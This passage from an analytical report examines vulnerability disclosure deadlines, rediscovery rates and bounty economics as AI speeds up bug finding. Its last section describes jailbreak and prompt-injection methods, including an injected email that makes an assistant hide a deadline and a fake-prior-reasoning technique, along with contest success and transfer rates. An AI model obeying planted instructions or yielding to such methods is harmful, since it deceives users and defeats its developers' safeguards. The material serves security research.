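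In those two models, the vendor is the one that needs pressure. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a larger role to the attacker, who decides whether searching for a zero-day is worth the cost. Disclosure in this model means releasing an update, which users install only if the protection outweighs the trouble. Canann finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the attacker's search cost is low. If the search cost is high, an update may reveal a flaw that the attacker would not have looked for. If it is low, the attacker is likely to attack with or without the update, and the update at least protects the users who install it.

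In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start from Canann's result but are more pessimistic. They argue that as AI pushes the cost of search towards zero, controlling the disclosure date stops giving defenders a head start. Defenders can still get one if they receive a new AI model before attackers do.

The model treats disclosure as a race between a defender and an attacker. In each round the defender can try to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or release it, and after release must wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the released patch. Giving both sides the same better AI model does not help the defender and can do harm, because the defender still has more steps to complete. Giving it to defenders first reduces attacks.

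In the exposure formula, early access lets defenders find and fix flaws while *r* is still low. This benefit depends on attackers being a generation behind, which the model assumes for the length of the head start. Its figures for what AI adds to each step are estimates from a panel of language models, not measurements, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

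Given the break-even shares, the best embargo length depends heavily on how vendors respond to a deadline. Most of the evidence on their response comes from organizations that set deadlines themselves, and none comes from a controlled trial.

Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, according to Schoen (2022). They missed the deadline for only one flaw that year, although they needed a 14-day grace period for 14% of flaws. Project Zero's basic deadline was 90 days throughout, so a change in its length can't explain the faster fixes. Vendors may have learned to take the deadline seriously, or they may have been releasing updates more often for other reasons.

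Comparisons over time with a single vendor or programme also suggest that deadlines speed up fixes, but they give little detail. Project Zero (2019) saw one vendor respond 40% faster, but the team chose that example while defending its own policy. The Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme, cut its deadline from 180 days to 120 days. It reports in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* that the change helped reduce fix times, but doesn't say by how much.

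An outside assessment, *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011), examined deadlines of 45 to 182 days that three research organizations had recently introduced. It found strong evidence that the Zero Day Initiative's 182-day deadline, the longest, sped up patches, but also evidence that more flaws became public without a patch. Indirect evidence suggested that deadlines of 45 and 60 days might be impractical. Vendors now have automated testing and AI tools that may have changed what is practical since 2011.

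Project Zero also tried rewarding vendors for finishing early. In 2020 it published every report on day 90, even if the patch had come out sooner. A vendor that released a patch on day 40 gave users 50 days to install it before the details appeared. Willis (2021) reports no significant change in how long vendors took to release patches. Vendors still complained that details came out before most users had updated, so the team began allowing a separate 30 days for installation.

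The 2020 trial, like the Zero Day Initiative's medians, suggests that vendors work towards the deadline. If so, shorter deadlines should speed up fixes only until vendors are writing and testing patches as fast as they can. In 2021, Willis thought that going straight to 60 days would be too abrupt for most vendors.

A large finder could test this directly by giving randomly chosen reports a 60-day deadline and the rest a 90-day one, then comparing the fix times and the share of flaws that vendors fail to fix. Few organizations report enough flaws for such a test, but AI developers now do.

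### When reports outrun repairs

A deadline can get a slow vendor to start sooner, but it doesn't give the vendor more engineers. Faghani models repair as a queue that stays stable only if reports needing a fix arrive more slowly than staff can handle them. If AI multiplies those reports, the vendor must increase its capacity by the same factor, or the queue will eventually grow without limit.

A vendor that can fix 20 flaws a month but receives 30 adds ten to its backlog each month. After a year the backlog is 120 flaws, or six months' work, so a new report waits 180 days for its fix. Under the exposure formula, that wait produces four times as much exposure as a 90-day wait when *r* is low, even if attackers have become no better at searching.

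Now suppose that half the reports carry a strict deadline and the vendor fixes those first. Each month it fixes all 15 of them and has time for only five of the other 15. The backlog after a year is still 120 reports, but now none of them has a deadline, and at five a month they would take two years to fix. A finder who sets a deadline sees prompt fixes and may conclude that the deadline made the vendor faster.

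This reordering can increase total exposure, because a flaw's expected exposure grows faster than the wait for its fix. If two flaws would each have taken 90 days to fix and a deadline changes those times to 30 and 150 days, the total expected exposure at the lowest rate rises from 1.3 to 1.9 days. The change helps only if attackers are more than twice as likely to find the flaw that moves forward, or if that flaw would do more than twice the damage. A finder who sets the same deadline for every flaw doesn't help the vendor judge which ones meet that condition.

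If every finder adopts the same deadline, no finder can get ahead of the others by setting a shorter one. A vendor that can fix only two thirds of the reports it receives will eventually let the other third become public unfixed, and faster discovery then leads directly to the harm of publishing without a fix.

Overload can itself also worsen the order in which flaws are handled. Faghani assumes that staff sort reports less accurately once they have more than they can assess, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Rushing also risks incomplete patches. The Zero Day Initiative introduced separate deadlines for flaws left by incomplete fixes because customers were paying to install the same repair twice. But in Arora and colleagues' model, a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch.

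Faghani also simulated how attacks spread through a company's network when discovery runs at eight times its normal speed. According to the abstract, dividing a network into isolated parts can limit the spread more than faster repair does. But in the results published for networks with a few heavily connected systems, doubling repair capacity worked better. It left 66% of the systems compromised, weighted by importance, compared with 83% after isolation and 62% with both. The data are invented, so these percentages can't be used to predict what would happen at real companies.

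AI may supply some of that capacity. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that finding and repairing flaws are both becoming easier, and that the limit is now the work that follows once someone records a finding. A model can draft a patch in minutes, but the vendor still has to decide which findings matter, test the change with other software and get it to users. If writing the patch was only a small part of the work, a tool that writes patches ten times as fast will shorten the total fix time by much less than a factor of ten.

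### Duplicates and the reward for reporting

More rediscovery by friendly researchers does no direct harm, but it can weaken their reason to search, because most bounties pay only the first finder. If a flaw earns $10,000 and 10% of valid reports are duplicates, the expected reward for a valid report is $9,000. If a third are duplicates, the Samba developer's rough estimate for that project, it falls to $6,667. A researcher whose search costs $8,000 in time and computing would then stop.

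*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a race between researchers and attackers for the same severe flaws. A researcher takes part only if the expected reward covers the cost of joining, which bounty platforms have raised by demanding working demonstrations or deposits. When that cost rises in the paper's main example, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to 9, and attackers win the race for 41% more flaws.

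The vendor can still gain overall if handling reports is expensive enough, because fewer now arrive. Oyama and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and did not model duplicates. But an unpaid duplicate reduces a researcher's return much as a joining fee does. It doesn't reduce an attacker's return, because an attacker can use a flaw that someone else has reported until the vendor fixes it.

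Some evidence suggests that duplicates grow faster than participation. Zrahia and colleagues found that when the COVID-19 pandemic brought more researchers to a bounty platform, valid duplicate reports rose disproportionately and reduced the expected reward.

Money may matter less than this suggests. Sridhar and Ng estimated from more than 3,800 monthly programme records on the HackerOne platform that researchers respond only weakly to larger bounties, and inferred that most have other motives. Duplicates may still discourage them, because a duplicate often brings no public credit either. AI also reduces the researcher's costs. If the $8,000 search now costs $4,000, it still pays when a third of reports are duplicates.

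Paying only the first finder encourages prompt reports, but a later finder who is paid nothing still knows of an unfixed flaw and may feel less obliged to keep it quiet. Faster fixes reduce this problem and give attackers less time to exploit the flaw.

The race in this model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge evidence that the two groups often look for different ones, in which case losing researchers helps attackers less than the 41% figure implies.

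### Which unknowns would change the answer

The case for a 30-day deadline depends heavily on the hostile rediscovery rate, which nobody has measured. If the rate equals RAND's figure, early publication does net harm unless vendors fix 99% of flaws by day 30. At ten times that rate they must still fix 90%, and at a hundred times they must fix 40%.

The share of flaws that attackers already hold when a researcher reports them could matter just as much. If it were 30%, the break-even share at RAND's rate would drop from 99% to 69%. Public records give only a lower bound of about 0.4%. We get this by multiplying the 0.9% of published flaws with evidence of exploitation by the 43% of exploited flaws in Mosk's study that attackers were already using at publication. The bound is rough because the two percentages come from different samples.

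The extra harm from each day a flaw is public is also unknown and varies from flaw to flaw. A flaw in a feature that users can switch off is a much better candidate for early publication than one in a component that every program needs.

Embargo length is easier to measure. Mosk's measure, the gap between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record, is a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure. It could show whether shorter deadlines are shortening embargoes, but not whether users are safer.

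Repeated runs of the same search remain the best available guide to the rate for a single flaw. If every run finds the flaw, the finder should press for a fix within weeks, and has less to lose by publishing if none arrives. If only one run finds it, the vendor has a better claim to the full 90 days.

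## Disclosure policies and the proposals to change them

Most organizations give every vendor the same number of days before disclosing a flaw, and hardly any set the deadline according to how easy the flaw was to find. In 2026, several organizations shortened that period or stopped keeping some flaws secret at all.

Google's disclosure deadlines have moved in both directions. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software, partly because attackers often rediscovered flaws that vendors had left open for years. By February 2015, when Google extended Project Zero's deadline to the rest of the company, the limit was 90 days. From 2021, under a rule known as 90+30, if a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install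 the patch. Willis expected to shorten both periods soon, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they stayed the same until November 2026. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product were affected and when the deadline would expire, so that companies building on the product could prepare. The trial also covered flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder.

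### Publication on a fixed day

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero replaced 90+30 with a rule that Silvanovich calls "Full X". The team now publishes each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028. The rule gives users no extra time to install a patch and ends the 14-day grace period for vendors that have almost finished one.

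Project Zero's *90+30 policy* illustrated the old rule with one vendor that releases a patch on day 47 and another that does so on day 83. The new rule would treat them like this:

| Rule | Publication if the patch comes on day 47 | Publication if the patch comes on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 | Day 77, 30 days after the patch | Day 113, 30 days after the patch |
| Full 90 | Day 90, 43 days after the patch | Day 90, 7 days after the patch |
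| Full 60 | Day 60, 13 days after the patch | Day 60, 23 days before the patch |
| Full 30 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |

The first step puts little pressure on vendors. If a vendor fixes a flaw in under 60 days, the details now come out later than under the old rule. The steps to 60 and 30 days would put more pressure on vendors.

Silvanovich attributes all of these changes to AI. Attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and somebody else is more likely to find a flaw during its embargo, so vendors need to fix flaws sooner. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details for another month hides little and can give users a false sense of safety. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old rule, it often had to contact a vendor several times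 to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. A fixed date needs no such agreement, and both sides can automate it.

The rule has few exceptions. If attackers are already using a flaw, a separate Google policy applies, which gave vendors seven days under the old rules. Project Zero may publish early if others have already made the details public, and will if the vendor asks. It has also made rare exceptions for hardware, such as for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and plans to continue.

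Severity doesn't affect the disclosure date, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that a vendor can't change the date by rating a flaw as minor. Silvanovich reasons that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. The browser records cast some doubt on that claim, since people rediscovered critical Chromium flaws more often than less severe ones. But her conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. If a flaw does twice as much damage per day, secret attacks and premature publication both do twice as much harm, so the best embargo length stays the same. Severity matters more when a vendor can't fix everything at once and has to choose what to fix first.

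Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. Their main worry was that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also expected to have to fix Project Zero's reports before more serious flaws reported by others, and expected some vendors to stop trying if they knew they could not meet the deadline. Silvanovich responds by pointing to the schedule, which gives vendors almost 14 months to prepare for the 30-day rule. This does less to address the objection about priorities than the other two, because the deadline will still lead vendors to prioritize Project Zero's reports in 2028.

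Current fix times suggest that 30 days is ambitious even for Google. Chrome's median for outside reports in 2026 was longer than that, so a 30-day deadline would have made more than half of those flaws public before Google fixed them, although flaws in reports that named an AI system were fixed faster. The 2020 trial also gives reason for doubt, because a fixed disclosure date did not make vendors noticeably faster, though the trial did not test a shorter deadline. The 60-day step will provide the first real evidence, and Project Zero will have 11 months to study it before the next cut.

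### Deadlines elsewhere

Other organizations still allow more time. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days. If a vendor misses that deadline without a good explanation, the programme publishes a limited advisory that includes advice on protection. If a vendor never answers, the programme can publish 15 business days after its first message. Vendors get 30, 60 or 90 days to fix a faulty patch, depending on how severe the flaw is and whether attacks are likely. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, also allows 120 days. CERT/CC has long published after 45 days by default, whether or not a fix exists, and changes the date only in unusual cases.

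Among AI developers, Anthropic already has a disclosure policy about as strict as the one Project Zero plans for 2028. Anthropic's backlog of unpatched reports shows how hard such a policy is to apply to many reports at once. Some of the reports may be false positives, but strict deadlines could still make thousands of real flaws public before they are fixed.

Linux developers have much shorter embargoes, which serve a different purpose. The private linux-distros mailing list lets the makers of Linux distributions prepare updates before a flaw becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* caps the embargo at 14 days and recommends less than seven. A flaw generally counts as public under the list's rules if a fix is in a public code repository. The kernel's security team can hold back a finished fix only to let others test it and roll it out, for up to seven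 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

| Organization or list | Days allowed | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 | Report to the vendor |
| VulnCheck | 120 | Report to the vendor |
| Project Zero | 90, then 60, then 30 | Report to the vendor |
| CERT/CC | 45 | Report to the vendor |
| Anthropic | 30 or 45 | Report to the vendor |
| linux-distros | At most 14 | First message to the list |
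| Linux kernel security team | Up to 7, rarely 14 | A fix is ready |

The last two deadlines conflict because a reporter who tells linux-distros too early may have to publish before the kernel developers have a fix. The Linux kernel documentation therefore strongly recommends contacting the list only after the maintainers have accepted a fix.

A deadline for the original project also does not account for people who get its software from another supplier. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* reported that two major distributions, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, still had no fix for a public flaw in the kernel's networking code. Anthropic had used the flaw to take full control of some servers.

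### The European reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds legal deadlines for informing authorities and affected users, but not for publishing details. As adopted, its reporting duties start on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

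Only exploitation triggers this duty, so the deadline does not start merely because two well-intentioned researchers find the same flaw. The act also requires reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. The failed attempts that the PHP2Shell vendors disagreed about would probably not have met this requirement.

The new EU rules exempt volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity, but they cover companies that build the same code into their products. In *The EU Is About to Make Linux's Vulnerability Management Problem Harder to Ignore*, Bar (2026) argues that the rules require companies to document how they manage vulnerabilities as well as patch them. A company that uses hundreds of open-source components will need records of which ones it ships and what it did about each flaw.

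### Treating AI-found bugs as public

Linux kernel developers stopped treating bugs found with AI assistance as secret in version 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The rule in the September 2026 kernel documentation for anyone who "resorted to AI assistance to identify a bug" is "you must treat it as public". The stated reason is that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters should still keep the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, private and give it to maintainers only if they ask.

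Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had proposed the rule in May in reply to a patch by Tarreau. He argued that a bug found with ordinary AI tools "IS NOT SECRET". Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, strongly agreed and pointed to the large number of duplicate reports. He added that the normal public process works very well, especially when a report comes with a fix. Torvalds made an exception for bugs that take special hardware or the resources of a state to find. The documentation has no such exception, so it also covers bugs that were very expensive to find.

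Greg Dahlman had already raised that problem in April, in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Jeremy Stanley, who started the thread, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found through AI research, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Dahlman answered that a flaw somebody finds with a small model on a desktop computer is different from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. The experiments support him, since every cheap model in AISLE's test found some of the flaws, while even GPT-5.5 usually missed the ones linked to Mythos.

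Stanley and Kroah-Hartman also worried that AI companies train their models on users' conversations, so a model could reveal a bug one user found to another. Dahlman thought this mattered little for the distribution lists, because their 14-day limit is far shorter than the time needed to train a major model.

Another developer, Joshua Peisach, objected in Tarreau's thread that publishing a bug draws attention to something few people had noticed, even if anyone could have found it. He cited Dirty Frag, which its finders publicized on a dedicated website before there was a patch. He also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program has a finite number of bugs. The best reply is that Linux developers make many fixes in public anyway, so an embargo mainly covers the time before somebody writes the fix, and an open discussion can shorten that time. A company that develops its fixes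 in private has more to lose by copying the rule.

The developers revised the guide again for Linux 7.4. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes new rules for first reports and follow-ups. Bugs found by AI still go through the public process without an embargo, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026).

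### Whether reports still deserve special treatment

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) extends the argument beyond Linux. Valsorda used to lead the security team for the Go programming language. He taught new members that they owed a prompt reply to anyone who reported a flaw, because reporters offered rare insight and kept it secret while the team wrote a fix. Now maintainers and attackers can run the same models and get similar results. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and Valsorda thinks a security inbox contains about as much noise as a model's output. He concludes that embargoes matter much less than they did and that maintainers should concentrate on sorting findings, fixing flaws quickly and preventing new ones.

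Valsorda expects attackers to have the same trouble sorting findings as defenders do. The cheap search by Paina and colleagues, for instance, left thousands of reports to sort. But if attackers do have this trouble, his premise counts against him, because they could learn which findings are real from public reports that maintainers have confirmed. Valsorda could reply that attackers would learn little from an unconfirmed report in a public tracker that they could not get from their own model. That reply would hold if maintainers confirmed the flaw and released the fix at almost the same time, but not if a confirmed flaw stayed unfixed for months.

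The effect on maintainers' work is also in dispute. Dahlman argued that dropping an embargo doesn't get a fix written any sooner and disrupts maintainers with more interruptions. Bressers, who writes about open-source security, thinks secrecy is the greater burden (*Dear Open Source Developers*, 2026). Developers working on a secret fix can't use their public repository, automated public tests or volunteer reviewers, and they have to remember who knows about which flaw. Volunteers now do this for many flaws at a time.

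Bressers was writing in support of curl, the download tool, whose maintainers had just decided to take low- and medium-severity reports in their public bug tracker. Earlier in the year they had closed their reporting channels for a month. Valsorda at first thought this went too far, but by the time he wrote his essay he could no longer find a good argument against it.

Curl's policy, which takes severity into account, is compatible with Project Zero's, which does not. An embargo takes about as much of maintainers' time for a minor flaw as for a severe one, but publishing a minor flaw early does less harm. Severity is therefore a better guide to whether a flaw needs an embargo than to how long the embargo should last. Openwall applies a similar principle to the linux-distros list, preferring that people report low-severity flaws publicly right away.

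Bressers admits that he is speculating, and that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers. He also expects companies to demand immediate fixes for public flaws so that they can pass security audits. He answers that open-source licenses provide the software "as is", so volunteers are free to refuse. Those terms protect the volunteers, but not the people using a program whose flaw remains unfixed.

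### Coordination and trust

Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, defends coordinated disclosure. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI can't outweigh the need for a process based on human trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), a Spanish article with the same title, adds that somebody still has to confirm each finding, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. These tasks fall to researchers, maintainers, engineers and users, who need to trust each other to do them well.

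However, trust among the members of an embargo can't stop an outsider with a similar model from finding the flaw. Red Hat also has a commercial interest in embargoes, since early notice lets it prepare an update for customers by the day of publication. Its best reply is that coordination still helps after secrecy fails. If information leaks, Red Hat considers the embargo broken and discloses the flaw immediately so that customers know the risk. Partners who agree on such a rule in advance have less to argue about after a leak, as the PHP2Shell dispute showed.

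Moussouris expects many more disclosures that involve several vendors, because people with AI tools are searching the same widely used code. Coordinating a disclosure becomes much more complex with each additional party.

Early-notice lists are especially contentious. One participant in a Mastodon discussion called all of them leaks. The security specialist zmanion replied that Linux should still give distributors one or two weeks' notice, because even if the news leaks, the result is no worse than giving no notice. That is roughly true if distributors need the same time to prepare an update either way. But users don't know to protect themselves during a quiet leak, as they would after a public announcement.

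Wingo, Schneidereit and Fallin (2026) discussed a compromise for Wasmtime, a program that runs code in an isolated environment. The project had been announcing its security releases in advance. It could instead keep a private list, open to anyone who plausibly needs the patch for a live service. This would avoid hinting to everyone that a vulnerability exists, but an attacker could invent a plausible need to join the list.

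Project Zero's early notices carry a similar risk. In 2025, Willis expected that naming the vendor and product would not materially help anyone find the flaw. But Chainguard found PHP2Shell the same night a similar hint appeared, so early notices now look riskier than they did when the trial began.

### Paying for repairs first

All of these policies determine who knows about a flaw before it is fixed. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, puts more emphasis on producing fixes faster. In the abstract of her article, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), she argues that the software industry for decades prioritized fast releases over secure design, and that AI is now exposing the results. She wants governments, vendors and critical infrastructure operators to speed up repairs, coordinate patching on a large scale and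 keep investing in automated repair.

Her proposal addresses the bottleneck seen in Anthropic's backlog. It also avoids the main drawback of a shorter deadline, because a faster fix reduces exposure without giving attackers any information before the fix is ready.

Among the blog readers who objected, Clive Robinson expected a large initial workload that would soon shrink, because AI is mostly finding variations on known mistakes. He thought it more productive to fix the causes of bad code. But if the surge is temporary, it makes sense to pay for extra help now, while many people are finding the same old flaws. Better design prevents future flaws but doesn't fix software already in use. Another reader pointed out in June that automated repair tools were not readily available and that many factories and hospitals run products their makers no longer support. These users need money to replace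 the products, since money for writing patches won't help them.

There is some evidence that companies can fix flaws in bulk when they pay for it. IBM (2026) announced in October that Lightwell, a programme it runs with Red Hat, had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. Business customers can also submit the open-source components they use for priority review and repair. The announcement promotes a commercial service. A market of this kind will favor the components that large customers depend on, but public money could pay for work on the others.

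Finders can also help fix the bugs they report. In their documentation, the Linux kernel developers ask people who use AI to have their tool write a fix, and to test it, before they report a bug. ZeroPath, a security firm, sets deadlines but offers to supply fixes where possible, and is somewhat lenient with vendors that finish slightly late. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers that fix a flaw in somebody else's component to share the fix with its maintainers. Maintainers still have to review any fix they receive, so it saves them only part of the time.

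### Protecting users without a shorter clock

A project can keep its fix private until the release, which might have prevented the suspicious requests to Madhavapeddy's website. But outsiders then can't test or review the fix before it ships, so a volunteer project may want to reserve private fixes for its most severe flaws.

Temporary mitigations, such as disabling the affected feature, can protect users sooner than a patch can. Evans and colleagues chose a 60-day deadline in 2010 because they thought that, after that long, users were better off knowing enough to turn off a service or restrict access to it. Silvanovich sees more vendors experimenting with temporary mitigations, including disabling parts of their own code. A vendor that runs its software as an online service can do this without explaining why. For software on users' own machines, advice to disable a feature can show attackers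 where to look for the vulnerability.

Some security companies protect their customers during the embargo. When it notifies the vendor, the Zero Day Initiative may also send Trend Micro's customers filters that block attacks. VulnCheck may give its customers details of the flaw before there is a fix. These customers are safer, but everyone else has to wait, and more people could leak the secret.

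Automatic updates could reduce exposure more than any change to a deadline. Project Zero now assumes that attackers can use a flaw as soon as its patch is out. If so, the accounting firm in the first example, which takes 42 days to install the patch, is exposed to every attacker for all 42 days. By the exposure formula, rediscovery during a 90-day embargo adds about six days of exposure on average, even at ten times RAND's rate. An overnight update would cut the 42 days to one. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require automatic security updates by default where applicable. They don't suit all equipment, however. Robinson, who has designed medical and telecommunications devices, recalls waits of up to a year for approval tests.

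Early access to new AI models lets defenders search for flaws before anyone else has one to report. In April 2026, Anthropic worked with the Linux Foundation to give some open-source developers access to its newest model for security reviews, according to LWN.net's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026). Mosk's study of large firms with the same kind of access found that the number of flaws they disclosed rose sharply, with no sign that fixes slowed. Projects without early access lack this advantage, and attackers may target them instead.

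The head start is also short. Valsorda expects open models to catch up within one to three months, though most of the measured delays are longer. A vendor working at the typical speed in the Zero Day Initiative's records would need nearly all of a four-month head start to repair the flaws it found in the first week.

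## How often the same jailbreak is found again

Disclosure policies rely on people being able to tell when two reports describe the same flaw. In ordinary software they usually can, because a maintainer can repair the code behind one report and check whether the other attack still works. An AI model has no faulty line of code to repair, because its developer trains it on examples until it mostly behaves as intended. The developer often can't explain why a particular input makes the model misbehave.

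### Kinds of flaw in an AI model

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer used training or filters to prevent, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. The attacker is usually the person using the model.

In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of an assistant that checks a user's email. A fake marketing message contains instructions to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant. Some researchers also use "prompt injection" for attacks typed directly into the chat, so the term overlaps with "jailbreak".

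A model can also leak passages from its training data, which may include personal details. These leaks are the easiest to match, since two people who extract the same passage have found the same leak. But the large contests and bounties tested jailbreaks and prompt injections, so they provide no evidence on how often people rediscover leaks.

### What makes two jailbreaks the same

Suppose one person gets a forbidden answer by asking the model to play a character in a novel, another by asking it to play a character in a film, and a third by writing the question in a cipher. These count as three flaws if a flaw is defined by its wording, and two if it is defined by its method. They may count as one if all three work because the model learned to refuse dangerous questions only in their familiar forms.

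For PHP2Shell, the root cause was the best unit for deciding whether two findings were the same, but a model's developer can often only guess at the root cause of a jailbreak. A more practical test of whether two jailbreaks are the same is whether one repair stops both. Blocking a phrase stops one wording, but training a filter to recognize role-play may stop both the request framed as a novel and the one framed as a film.

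Even that test has to be repeated, because a jailbreak may work on one try and fail on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, the success rate was at least 50% but well below 100%. An attack that works half the time also fails half the time, so a single failed test after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Five failures in a row would be stronger evidence, since such an attack would fail that often by chance only about 3% of the time.

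The collision rate depends heavily on how a collision is defined. Dziemian and colleagues analyzed a 2026 contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 simulated tasks by planting instructions. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

| What counts as the same flaw | Overlap among the attacks |
|---|---|
| Identical wording | Unknown, because the published totals leave out exact copies |
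| Nearly identical wording | One group of 19 attacks from nine people, and four groups from one person each |
| A shared method | Roughly half of all pairs, if every method is equally common |
| The same model doing the same forbidden thing | At least 94% of successes repeat an earlier one |

The second row comes from a search for near-copies that worked in at least three tasks. The search found 117 attacks in five groups. Only one group, with 19 attacks (under 1% of all successes), included attacks by more than one author. The search excluded near-copies that worked in only one or two tasks, so the true overlap is higher.

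For the third row, Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 methods and found that an attempt used about four on average. If every attack used exactly four methods, chosen at random, two attacks would have a 50% chance of sharing at least one. Some methods are more popular, which should raise the figure.

For the last row, 13 models and 41 tasks make at most 533 combinations, so at least 8,115 of the 8,648 successes were on a combination where an earlier attack had already succeeded. Many of these repeats came from the same person, so they are not all collisions.

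Repeats are very common if two jailbreaks count as the same when they produce the same result, which is what an attacker cares about most. But a developer who can block only one wording at a time has to treat each wording as a separate flaw. There are thousands of these, and two people are unlikely to report most of them in the same words.

### Two public contests

An earlier Gray Swan contest, held in March and April 2025, was several times as large. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded (3.4%), close to the 3.2% success rate in 2026. Comparing the two rates is not a fair way to measure progress, because the tasks and models differed and the 2026 contestants also had to hide the attack from the user.

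Every model in the 2025 contest failed in every type of task. The organizers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly every task within 10 to 100 tries. Results varied more between models in the 2026 contest. Contestants got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to break its rules in all 37 tasks of the main rounds, but got Claude Opus 4.5 to do so in only 13.

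Some methods lasted from one contest to the next. In 2025, one common method was to feed the model invented reasoning so that it behaved as if it had already considered and approved the request. In 2026, the same method had the highest success rate of the 27 methods tested, on a newer set of models. Unlike a properly repaired software flaw, a jailbreak method can keep working on new models long after it becomes public, so a rediscovered method may still be dangerous.

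Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attacks were running out. Rescorla used a similar pattern in software to argue that the supply of bugs might be endless. The argument is weaker for these jailbreaks, because nobody repaired the models during the contest and people could reword an attack that had already worked. On some models successes rose faster for a while, apparently after somebody found a good template and reused it.

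### Attacks that carry over to other models

A jailbreak can work on models from companies that share no code, whereas a software vulnerability usually affects only one program or those that share its code. The best-known early demonstration, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), used an automated search to find strings of characters that made freely downloadable models comply with harmful requests. Some of the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots, although the search had no access to the chatbots' internal workings.

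Jailbreaks found on one model still sometimes work on another, and how often they do depends heavily on the two models. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* covers jailbreaks that people found on small downloadable models and that then worked on leading ones.

Dziemian and colleagues measured how often an attack that works on one model also works on others by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to break, and only 44 of the attacks had first succeeded on it. Those 44 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On more vulnerable models, they worked 25% to 64% of the time. The 2025 contest had the same pattern,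 and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

Someone who breaks the most resistant model therefore probably has a working attack on most of its competitors too. An attack on a weak model is much less likely to work on a strong one. These rates may overstate how often attacks transfer in general, because contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to others before submitting it. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes, so the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 may reflect the style of only a few contestants.

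Transfer measures how well a known attack works on another model, not how likely a second person is to think of it. But transfer makes collisions more likely, because people searching any of the affected models can find the attack. If an attack works on ten models, and the people testing each one have an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of finding it in a given month, the chance that at least one group finds it that month is about 18%.

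### Bounties on guarded models

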